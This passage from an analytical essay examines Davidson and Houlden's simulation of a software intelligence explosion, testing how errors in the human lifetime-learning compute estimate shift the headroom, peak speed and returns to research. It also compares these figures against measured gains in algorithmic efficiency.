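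The difference between downwards and upwards improvement is easy to see at the top of their range for total headroom, 16 OOMs. Suppose ASARA's training takes 1e28 FLOP and software then improves by 16 OOMs. If the improvement were downwards, a developer could train an equally capable AI with 1e12 FLOP, which is what a brain does in a thousandth of a second. No learner could acquire an expert's abilities with so little computation. If the improvement were upwards, the developer would still use 1e28 FLOP, but the resulting AI would be as capable as one trained with 1e44 FLOP and ASARA's original software. This is also hard to imagine, but it is not obviously impossible.

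Most historical evidence concerns downwards improvement. Davidson and Houlden report Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by 2 OOMs in three years, and that Epoch AI found no period with much larger gains. They took this as a reason to doubt headroom of 10 OOMs or more. The reader who had corrected their sum replied that this is weaker evidence about upwards improvement, where there should be more room, and Davidson agreed that this weakened the argument. A better test would be to train the best possible model today with GPT-2's compute and estimate how much compute 2019 methods would have needed to match it. Davidson knew of no data from such a test.

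Several of the seven factors, however, come from reasoning about downwards improvement. The factor for the brain's shortage of data is based on how much less compute a network could use to reach the same loss, and the factor for relevance is based on how much sooner a person could reach the same expertise. Using these figures for upwards improvement assumes that a method that saves a factor of ten at human level will still save a factor of ten at much higher levels. This assumption might fail for relevance, for example, if an AI that studied only AI research ran out of useful material.

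The estimate therefore can't show how little compute it will eventually take to train a human-level AI. Someone who wants to know whether a small company could eventually train its own ASARA needs to know the downwards limit, which is probably much less than 6 to 16 OOMs away.

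## Carrying the range into forecasts of a software intelligence explosion

The headroom of 6 to 16 OOMs is one of four inputs to Davidson and Houlden's simulation of the explosion. The simulation keeps the stock of chips fixed and calculates how long each doubling of software takes after a company deploys ASARA. An error in the estimate of lifetime learning compute changes both how far software can improve and how fast it improves along the way.

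### How the simulation works

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the feedback loop with an imaginary company whose AI researchers each write one paper a month. The company starts with one AI researcher, and its first two papers double the efficiency of its software, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and an infinite number of them would fit into eight months.

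Research gets harder in both cases, but in the second case the number of papers needed grows more slowly than the workforce, which doubles each time. The returns to software R&D (r) are about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

Davidson and Houlden add two complications. One is that a larger workforce doesn't speed up research in proportion, because researchers get in one another's way and the computing power for experiments stays the same. The other is that software has a limit. Their starting point is a standard equation from the economics of growth, which simplifies to:

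growth rate of software = constant × S^(λα − β)

S is the level of software. Because AI does all the research, the amount of research labour rises in proportion to S. The other three symbols are fixed numbers, shown here with their median values:

- λ (0.6) allows for the diminishing returns to researchers working in parallel.
- α (0.5) is the importance of research labour, as opposed to computing power for experiments.
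- β (0.25) describes how quickly improvements become harder to find.

When software doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λα − β), so the time to the next doubling changes by the inverse, 2^(β − λα). Davidson and Houlden then define p = λα and r = λα ÷ β, because they have better evidence about r than about β. The factor becomes:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

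At the median values of p (0.3) and r (1.2), each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. The value of p determines how sharply progress speeds up or slows down. With r at 3, each doubling would take 63% as long as the one before if p were 1, but 87% as long if p were 0.3.

The equation also assumes that extra research labour can partly make up for a shortage of computing power (in economic terms, the elasticity of substitution between them is 1). If research needed the two in fixed proportions, a company with a fixed stock of chips would gain little from more AI researchers.

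With r above 1 and no limit, software would become infinitely good in a finite time. To prevent this, Davidson and Houlden make r fall by the same amount after every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the effective limits. If r starts at r0 and the limits are D doublings away, the simulation repeats these steps:

1. Software doubles, which takes the current doubling time.
2. The doubling time changes by a factor of 2^(p(1/r − 1)).
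3. r falls by r0 ÷ D.

### Converting years of progress into doublings

In the simulation, "software" measures research labour. It doubles when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. Davidson and Houlden shorten this to six months to include improvements developers make to a model after training. They then halve it to three months, because doubling training efficiency is about as useful as doubling the number of copies twice.

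By this measure, software has therefore doubled four times a year. The paper attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to growing compute, so software alone has to double eight times to match one year of overall progress. "Three years of progress in one year" means that software doubles 24 times in a year, six times as often as before ASARA.

A footnote in the paper puts the distance to the limits at four doublings of effective compute per year, each worth two doublings of software, so the rate is again eight software doublings per year. The published results also fit only a rate of eight. If the rate were four, even limits 16 years away would be only 64 software doublings off, and no run could produce the 80 doublings that make up ten years of progress.

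### The four inputs

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress from ASARA | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Starting value of r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits, in years of overall progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The simulation runs many times, each time with a random value for each input. Every distance between 6 and 16 years is equally likely. The other three inputs have log-uniform distributions, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32.

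Several estimates of the initial speed-up are higher than the median of 8. AI researchers whom Forethought interviewed gave answers equivalent to a factor of 10 when asked about the total effect, and 28 when asked about each source separately. The growth equation gives 15, the product of 30^0.3 = 2.8 for having 30 times as many researchers and 30^0.5 = 5.5 for having each of them think 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure partly because weaker AI systems will probably have made the easiest improvements before ASARA arrives.

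The median for r comes from a single measurement and five adjustments:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None: Epoch AI's estimate for training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to invent algorithms for | 1.7 |
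| Software is closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

The adjustments raise r almost threefold and then lower it by slightly more, so the result depends heavily on judgement. The measurement of r is uncertain too. Forethought gives Epoch AI's range for computer vision as 0.8 to 2.4, with central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that such estimates rest on weak data and badly specified models, although they still give a substantial probability that r is above 1. It recommends targeted experiments instead.

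### The forecast

In a run with every input at its median, the first doubling takes three months divided by 8, or 11.4 days. The limits are 11 × 8 = 88 doublings away, so r falls by 1.2 ÷ 88 = 0.014 with each doubling.

| Progress since ASARA, in years' worth | r | Next doubling takes | Months since ASARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 0 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 9.2 days | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 8.6 days | 5.0 |
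| 3 | 0.87 | 9.7 days | 7.3 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 13.8 days | 10.3 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 26.8 days | 15.1 |

The pace of progress rises for about five months, but only by a third. Most of the speed comes from the initial jump when the company deploys ASARA. The first year brings about 4.4 years' worth of progress, and by the end of that year the pace is well below its peak.

Across all their runs, Davidson and Houlden got these results:

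| Progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

For comparison, OpenAI took three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. The authors warn against taking more than one significant figure seriously, and they round the one-year results to 60% and 20% in their summary.

They also tested a version in which training runs have to get shorter as progress speeds up. Each time the pace doubles, developers use one doubling of software to halve the length of training instead of making the AI more capable. Adding this assumption changed the chance of at least three years' progress by no more than a percentage point.

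### How the lifetime total changes the headroom

The effects of other lifetime totals given below come from putting different numbers into Davidson and Houlden's equations and are not results from the paper.

The simplest effect is on the distance to the limits. Raising the lifetime estimate from 1e24 to 1e27 FLOP shortens the central distance from 11 OOMs to 8, and lowering it to 1e21 lengthens the distance to 14.

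This matters most to the chance of ten years' progress in one year, because a run can get that far only if the limits are more than ten years' progress away. In the published forecast, 60% of runs meet this condition and 18% of all runs reach ten years, so 30% of the runs that meet the condition succeed.

If the lifetime total is 1e27 and the whole range of distances moves down to between 3 and 13 years, only 30% of runs have limits more than ten years away. Those limits are also closer on average than before, so the chance of ten years' progress in one year falls from 18% to 9% or less. If the lifetime total is 1e21 and the distances lie between 9 and 19 years, 90% of runs have limits more than ten years away, and the chance rises to at least 27%.

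Davidson and Houlden ran a version of the simulation with the same range of 9 to 19. It starts from today's AI instead of ASARA, so it has further to go, and AI speeds up research gradually. In 32% of runs, ten years' progress happens within a year, partly because this version uses higher values of r.

The lifetime total has much less influence on a typical run. With the other inputs at their medians, the first year brings 3.9 years' worth of progress if the limits are 8 years' worth away, 4.4 if they are 11 away and 4.9 if they are 14 away. Moving from 8 to 14 reflects a millionfold difference in the lifetime total, but it adds only one year's worth of progress because a typical run slows down long before it nears the limits.

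These figures apply the whole error to the training gap. If the error is in the brain rate and the definition of ASARA stays fixed, each OOM of error changes the headroom by about 1.5 OOMs. If the forecaster instead lets the number of AI workers change, the error changes the initial speed-up. For example, with a brain rate of 1e13 FLOP/s, the company would have 100 times as many workers, and software progress would start 100^0.3 ≈ 4 times as fast.

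Forecasts that include better chips, or more of them, are less sensitive to errors in the estimate of lifetime compute. In its note on physical limits, Forethought estimates that better chip technology would raise the possible growth in effective compute from 12 orders of magnitude to 18, and that also making more chips would raise it to 23 with the energy available on Earth or 32 with all the energy the sun gives off. An error of 3 orders of magnitude in the lifetime estimate is a quarter of 12 but less than a tenth of 32.

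### How the lifetime total changes the top speed

Progress accelerates until r has fallen to 1. Because r falls linearly from r0 to zero, this happens once software has covered 1 − 1/r0 of the distance to the limits. If the limits are 11 OOMs away and r0 is 1.2, the median, acceleration lasts for one-sixth of the distance, or 1.8 OOMs. If r0 is 2.4, it lasts for 58% of the distance, or 6.4 OOMs.

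The lifetime total does not affect this share, but it does affect how many doublings the share contains. Each doubling before that point multiplies the speed by 2^(p(1 − 1/r)). Adding up the exponents, and treating the doublings as a smooth process, gives the top speed relative to the speed just after ASARA's deployment:

peak speed ÷ initial speed = 2^(Dp(1 − 1/r0 − ln(r0)/r0))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For limits 11 years away, D is 88. With p at 0.3 and r0 at 2.4, the calculation is:

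- 1/r0 = 0.417
- ln(r0)/r0 = 0.875 ÷ 2.4 = 0.365
- 1 − 0.417 − 0.365 = 0.219
- Exponent: 88 × 0.3 × 0.219 = 5.8
- Peak speed: 2^5.8, or about 55 times the initial speed

The step-by-step simulation gives peaks about 2% higher when r0 is 1.2 and about 6% higher when it is 2.4. The table repeats the calculation for other starting values of r and for the three distances.

| r0 | Share of the distance before r reaches 1 | Peak with limits 8 years away | 11 years away | 14 years away |
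|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.8 | 44% | 4.8 | 8.6 | 16 |
| 2.4 | 58% | 18 | 55 | 162 |
| 3.6 | 72% | 130 | 820 | 5,100 |

At the median r0, moving the lifetime total by three OOMs hardly changes the peak. At an r0 of 2.4 it changes the peak about threefold, and at 3.6 more than sixfold. The lifetime estimate therefore matters a great deal only if returns to research are high. Davidson and Houlden's distribution puts about 18% probability on r0 above 2.4.

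The highest peaks are not believable as forecasts. The initial speed is already 8 times the recent pace, so a peak of 820 times that speed would mean software doubling every 20 minutes, and nobody could train new models that quickly. In the alternative version of the simulation, where training runs have to shorten as progress accelerates, the peak of 55 falls to about 34.

The amount of progress in the first year is a more useful measure than the peak speed, which may last only a few days. With r0 at 2.4 and the other inputs at their medians, the first year brings about 7.5 years' worth of progress if the limits are 8 years' worth away, 10 if they are 11 away, and 13 if they are 14 away. Software covers more than 90% of the distance in each case, so when returns are this high, an error in the lifetime total carries over almost fully into the forecast.

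### How the lifetime total changes the starting value of r

The distance to the limits also affects r before the simulation begins. In the last adjustment, Davidson and Houlden reduced r from 1.7 to 1.2 because they expected software to be closer to its limits when ASARA arrives. They assumed that the limits were 10 OOMs away and that r would fall evenly to zero, by 0.17 per OOM. With 3 OOMs of progress by 2030, r falls to 1.7 − 0.51 = 1.19.

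If the limits were only 7 OOMs away, r would fall by 0.24 for each OOM and reach 0.97 by 2030. Progress would then slow as soon as the company deployed ASARA. If the limits were 13 OOMs away, r would still be 1.31 in 2030. The next table also gives the probability that r starts above 1, using Davidson and Houlden's threefold margin on either side of the median.

| Distance assumed, in OOMs | Median r in 2030 | Probability that r is above 1 |
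|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.97 | 49% |
| 10 | 1.19 | 58% |
| 13 | 1.31 | 62% |

A change of 3 OOMs in the lifetime total can therefore determine whether progress accelerates in the central forecast. The probabilities change much less, because r is very uncertain for other reasons too.

Changing r0 along with the distance to the limits affects a typical run more than changing the distance alone. The first year brings about 2.7 years' worth of progress with limits 8 years away and r0 at 0.97, and about 6.3 with limits 14 years away and r0 at 1.31. When only the distance changed, the figures were 3.9 and 4.9.

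The adjustment seems to mix up two distances, however. The 3 OOMs of progress happen before ASARA, so the 10 OOMs should be the distance from today's software. But the estimate behind that number is the one for ASARA, with a midpoint of 11. If 11 OOMs remain when ASARA arrives, today's software is 14 OOMs from the limits, which is also the midpoint in the version of the simulation that starts from today's AI. The calculation should then be:

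- 11 OOMs left at ASARA: 1.7 × 11/14 = 1.34
- 8 OOMs left at ASARA: 1.7 × 8/11 = 1.24
- 14 OOMs left at ASARA: 1.7 × 14/17 = 1.40

On this accounting, r starts above 1 in all three cases, and it would start below 1 only if the limits were less than 4.3 OOMs beyond ASARA. The lifetime estimate can therefore determine whether progress accelerates under Davidson and Houlden's original adjustment, but not under this corrected version. The correction would also raise their median r from 1.2 to about 1.3, making the whole forecast slightly faster.

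The simulation picks the limits and r independently, so a run with nearby limits is no more likely than any other to start with a low r. In reality, a higher lifetime total would imply both nearer limits and a lower r. Linking the two would make very slow and very fast explosions more common.

### Whether r falls in a straight line

All of these effects on speed depend on the assumption that r falls by an equal amount with every doubling. Davidson and Houlden have some reason to expect a decline, since returns to research diminish faster in most fields of technology than in software, and software may come to resemble those fields. But that evidence doesn't imply that the decline is linear, and they acknowledge that their assumption could be "too aggressive or too conservative". Forethought's earlier paper left the question open, saying that limits would eventually reduce r but that software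 might make enormous progress first.

Two other shapes show how much depends on the way r declines. In one, r halves over the first quarter of the distance, then declines evenly to zero. In the other, r stays constant for the first half of the distance and declines evenly over the second half. The peak speeds below assume that the limits are 11 years away and p is 0.3.

| How r declines | Peak when r0 is 1.2 | Peak when r0 is 2.4 |
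|---|---|---|
| Quickly at first | 1.1 | 8 |
| In a straight line | 1.3 | 55 |
| Not until halfway | 5.3 | 1,500 |

The peak is more sensitive to the shape of the decline than to a thousandfold error in the lifetime total. At r0 = 2.4, varying the lifetime total moves the peak between 18 and 162, while varying the shape moves it between 8 and 1,500. A forecaster would therefore learn more about how fast an explosion could become from evidence on how returns change as a technology matures than from a better estimate of the brain's FLOP/s.

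If r declined only late, its starting value would also no longer depend on the lifetime total. If r had not yet begun to fall by 2030, it would still be 1.7 whether the limits were 7, 10 or 13 OOMs away, and the lifetime total would affect only how long the acceleration lasted.

### Whether one OOM is worth one year

Davidson and Houlden convert the headroom from OOMs into years of progress by counting each tenfold increase in effective compute as one year. Their later conversion into doublings is slightly inconsistent with this, because a tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings and they use four, which is a sixteenfold increase.

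The strict conversion gives 6.6 doublings of software for each OOM instead of 8, so limits 11 OOMs away are 73 doublings away instead of 88. The difference is negligible when r0 is 1.2, but when r0 is 2.4 it halves the peak speed, from 55 times the initial speed to 28 times. Rounding therefore has about the same effect as raising the lifetime total by 2 OOMs.

The conversion also assumes that each OOM of effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has in recent years. Davidson and Houlden suggest this could be too optimistic, since developers may have to use a lot of compute to generate good training data, which they didn't need to do when they could use text people had already written. It could also be too pessimistic if researchers find ways to get more improvement from each OOM.

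This assumption is riskier when the limit is further away. If the lifetime total is 1e21 FLOP and software has 14 OOMs left, a forecaster must assume that the relationship seen over a few recent OOMs holds for 14 more, in systems that are already better than people at AI research. If later OOMs bring smaller improvements, the extra 3 OOMs from a low lifetime total are worth less than three years of progress. If the lifetime total is 1e27 FLOP, the relationship has to hold for only 8 OOMs, so the forecast of eight years' worth of progress depends less on extrapolation.

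## Checking the result against evidence that does not use the brain

The estimate of 6 to 16 OOMs of software headroom is based on the brain and a list of guesses about how to improve on it. Researchers can also measure, without reference to the brain, how much less compute developers need each year to train a model of a given ability. These measurements show fairly directly how fast software has been improving, but they are much weaker evidence of where the improvement will have to stop.

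### Measured gains in training efficiency

Forecasters have mostly used a figure of about 3 times a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated a total gain of 22,000 times, or 4.3 OOMs. The paper covered only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. It also assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. One of its authors accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the rate might be up to nine times slower without this assumption.

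Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a longer record of ability. A single benchmark is soon too easy to distinguish new models, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. They then assumed that capability depends on compute in this way:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the software. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same methods. Only three families of Meta's Llama models had enough data, and they gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year:

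yearly gain in efficiency = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The range is as wide as 1 to 50 mostly because k depends on just 12 models. The first two Llama families imply 5-fold and 4-fold gains a year, and the third implies a 20-fold gain. When the researchers followed the models with the best software instead of the most capable ones, the central figure rose to 9.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team. It takes a series of benchmark scores and tracks how the least compute used to reach each one fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate across the scores was 16 times a year, and a subjectively weighted average was about 60. Rates for individual scores ranged from 2 to 30,000, which suggests that a few unusual models can dominate a trend.

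A reader objected that the result came mainly from two models widely thought to have wasted compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3. According to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, removing both lowered the weighted average to 44 but left the median at 16, and the reader withdrew the claim. The reader still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks. MIRI expected 20 times for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

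MIRI's figure measures how quickly developers can reproduce an ability that somebody has already reached. This can be faster than progress at the frontier because a new model can learn from an older one's answers. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the BERT model's abilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. A software intelligence explosion requires progress at the frontier, where no better model exists to learn from, so the rates of 16 and 60 are probably too high for it.

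### How long the gap would take to close

Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10× a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The table shows how many years it would take at each rate to cover the central gap of 4 OOMs between ASARA's training and human learning, and the central headroom of 11 OOMs. At 6× a year, for example, 4 OOMs take 4 ÷ log10(6) = 5.1 years.

| Gain per year | Basis | Years for 4 OOMs | Years for 11 OOMs |
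|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The 2024 paper | 8.4 | 23.1 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 4.0 | 11.0 |
| 16 | MIRI, median, catching up | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average, catching up | 2.2 | 6.2 |

These times assume that progress continues at its recent pace, that people still do most of the research, and that compute keeps growing. A gap of 4 OOMs is in proportion to past progress, since the 2024 paper found slightly more than that in about a decade. Headroom of 11 OOMs would be two and a half times the total progress that paper measured.

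A faster rate also makes each OOM worth less than the year of progress that Davidson and Houlden assume. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, leading models improved by 0.55 units a year. With k at 0.168, that is equivalent to multiplying effective compute by e^(0.55 ÷ 0.168), or 26. A year of progress then takes 1.4 OOMs, so headroom of 6 to 16 OOMs amounts to 4 to 11 years of progress. Less than a fifth of that range leaves room for ten years of progress, compared with 60% in the published forecast. The conversion is only as reliable as the estimate of k, and the three Llama families give results from 1.2 to 2 OOMs a year.

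The same data support another of Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, that software has produced half of recent progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that even if compute had not grown, better software would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year, which is slightly over half of 0.55.

### Whether past gains reveal a ceiling

Davidson and Houlden's GPT-2 example, a fall of 2 OOMs in three years, is equivalent to a factor of 4.6 per year. It is the largest gain at a fixed level of ability that they cite, so a gain of 10 OOMs would be unprecedented.

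However, it is poor evidence of a ceiling. A gain that developers have achieved is only a minimum for what was possible, and three years is a short time. Developers also have little reason to keep reducing the cost of a model as weak as GPT-2. MIRI's data already contain a slightly larger gain. In March 2023, GPT-4 became the first model in the data to score above 20 on the index, and the trend since then implies that the compute needed for that score fell by about 2.2 OOMs in 28 months. Both examples also measure downwards improvement, while the headroom estimate is for upwards improvement.

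If software were close to its limits, progress should slow even as developers put in more effort. Ho and colleagues found instead that the capability of leading models grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. This is only slight evidence against nearby limits, because compute was growing too, and developers had just begun to train models to reason at length before answering, which may have been a large one-time improvement.

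### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models with and without the main inventions and compared the compute needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the inventions reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7. Even with published estimates for inventions they could not test, the total stayed below 100.

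They found most of the missing gain by comparing transformers with LSTMs, the older type of network that transformers replaced. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach one level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. The advantage grew with scale, so they extended the trend to the compute that notable models used in 2023:

- Replacing LSTMs with early transformers: 352 times
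- Balancing model size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended: 3.7 times
- Everything else: 2.6 times
- Total: about 3,400 times, or 3.5 OOMs

The first two changes account for 88% of the total, measured in OOMs. Much of the apparently steady progress may therefore have come from two inventions that became more valuable as developers bought more chips. A developer who stayed at 1e16 FLOP would have gained only a factor of about 20.

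The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the result depends on extrapolating their trends by about five OOMs of compute. A small error in the slope would change the figure of 352 considerably. The researchers also did not run experiments on training data, and their study stops in 2023.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the historical rate is too optimistic for a period in which the stock of chips stays the same. An invention that works better at larger scales would give a company only a one-time gain, set by the scale the company already has. They illustrate this with a series of ever larger transformers that use only part of the network for each token. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, but stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer throughout.

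Developing such inventions may also take a lot of compute. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed earlier advances and found that the largest ones had taken a lot of compute to develop and validate. A company with a fixed supply of chips can run only a limited number of experiments of that size, however many AI researchers it has.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the possibility that progress would be half as fast if training compute were held constant. That would halve r, the returns to software research, and the paper accepts that this "could very plausibly block" an explosion. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the probability that progress accelerates falls from 58% to 27% when the whole range for r is halved. With r at 0.6 instead of 1.2 and the other inputs at their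 medians, the first year brings about 1.5 years' worth of progress instead of 4.4.

Their median may already include some of that reduction, because they cut r from 3 to 1.7 to account for fixed hardware, a closely related problem. Halving the 3 instead, then applying their final 30% reduction, gives an r of about 1.05, at which progress still accelerates slightly.

Faster measured progress, by contrast, raises estimates of r. Epoch AI's newsletter points out that some estimates assume software improves threefold a year, and argues that a tenfold rate would raise them several-fold. By the definition of r, the increase should be about 2.1-fold, because a tenfold gain contains 2.1 times as many doublings as a threefold gain. That would almost exactly offset halving r to account for scale. However, neither correction applies directly to Davidson and Houlden's figure, because they start from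 computer vision data. The newsletter's author came to think an explosion less likely, but did not think the shortage of compute ruled it out.

All of this concerns how fast software approaches its limits. It does not lower them, since a company that can train with 1e28 FLOP might find a method that gives an enormous gain at that scale. But it weakens the comparison between a 4-OOM gap and the 4.3 OOMs of past progress, because much of that progress needed growing compute. It also makes the gap harder to define. If the brain's way of learning benefits more from scale than a transformer's does, the gap is wider for an expert's abilities than for a child's.

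### Gains that come from better data

Better data may explain much of the rest. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for everything that extra compute doesn't explain. Developers have moved from raw web pages to text that is heavily filtered or generated by other models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared how much models and data contributed to progress since 2019. They varied the model from GPT-2's design to OLMo-2's, and the data from about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked on Reddit to the much larger and better-filtered collections of 2025. They call it "naive" to conclude that most progress up to 2024 was better data engineering, so their experiment does not settle the question.

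Data would also help explain why the measured rates are so high. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If software had become 10 times more efficient each year, it would have become about a million times more efficient in between, which Epoch AI's newsletter describes as hard to believe because the two designs are fairly similar. It adds that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent inventions can't explain.

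These gains count as software progress in the headroom calculation, but developers have so far achieved them by drawing on human knowledge. They filter what people have written, pay experts to demonstrate their work, and build exercises in which a model reproduces software that people made. Once AI is better than the best human researchers, it will have to create better examples than any that exist.

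Forethought expects this to slow an explosion but not stop it. Developers can often set a problem and check the answer without being able to solve it themselves, so AI can learn from problems beyond human ability. The amount of data matters less, because software progress is defined as needing less compute and less data for the same result.

The paper also describes a "paradigm tax". Current models are good at working with the transformer because people have written millions of articles and programs about it. When AI invents a replacement, nobody will have written about it yet, so a model that needs many examples will be worse at using it. AI could generate the missing examples, but this takes compute and may not work as well as human writing.

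Forethought's main argument is that such handicaps slow every stage about equally, so if each step would have taken less time than the last without them, it still will. The author would be surprised if the handicaps made the explosion take more than twice as long. In the median run of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, doubling every duration would reduce the first year's progress from 4.4 years' worth to about 2.4. The argument depends on the handicap staying constant. If each improvement in data quality were harder to make than the last, r would fall as AI moved further beyond human ability, and the acceleration could end early.

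Data could also affect the ceiling. The top of Davidson and Houlden's range for better data quality, 3 to 300, relies on superhuman demonstrations. If AI can't produce many of them, the high end of the headroom falls by up to 2 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden are also unsure whether training from scratch will ever need as little data as people do, even after an explosion. They expect AI to match people through some combination of routes, such as learning while at work or practising on data that it generates itself. Needing more data than a person does not necessarily mean using more compute, but it would make the 4-OOM gap harder to close.

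### Forecasts that rely less on the brain

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* bases AGI's compute requirement on trends in coding tasks instead of the brain. A forecaster could use such a requirement in place of the 1e28 FLOP that Davidson and Houlden assume for ASARA. That would improve one of the two numbers being compared, but the forecaster would still need an estimate of the compute of human lifetime learning to measure the gap between them.

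For the period after AI has automated coding, the model focuses on research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Progress can accelerate on fixed chips if AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, a co-author, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows within a year of fully automated coding and a 43% chance that it follows within three. Superintelligence here means AI whose lead over the best humans at nearly all mental work is twice their lead over the median professional. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out automated chip production and the wider economy. These forecasts are mostly about how fast AI improves, but the runs that reach superintelligence assume that the limits to improvement lie beyond it.

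Erdil and Barnett (2025) are more sceptical and, according to Davidson and Houlden, doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one OOM of algorithmic progress. This contradicts an estimate of 6 to 16 OOMs of headroom only if the explosion ends because software has reached its limits. It could also end because research runs short of compute for experiments, leaving most of the headroom unused. The disagreement about acceleration is smaller than it looks, because progress accelerates for only 1.8 OOMs in Davidson and Houlden's median run. With the same distant limits, it would accelerate for one OOM if r started at 1.1 instead of 1.2.

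Epoch AI's newsletter also predicts that compute will hold an explosion back, but it gives about a 15% chance to 5 OOMs of software progress in a single year. If that estimate is right, there is at least about a 15% chance that software has 5 OOMs left to gain. Five OOMs would exceed the central estimate of the gap between ASARA's training and human learning.
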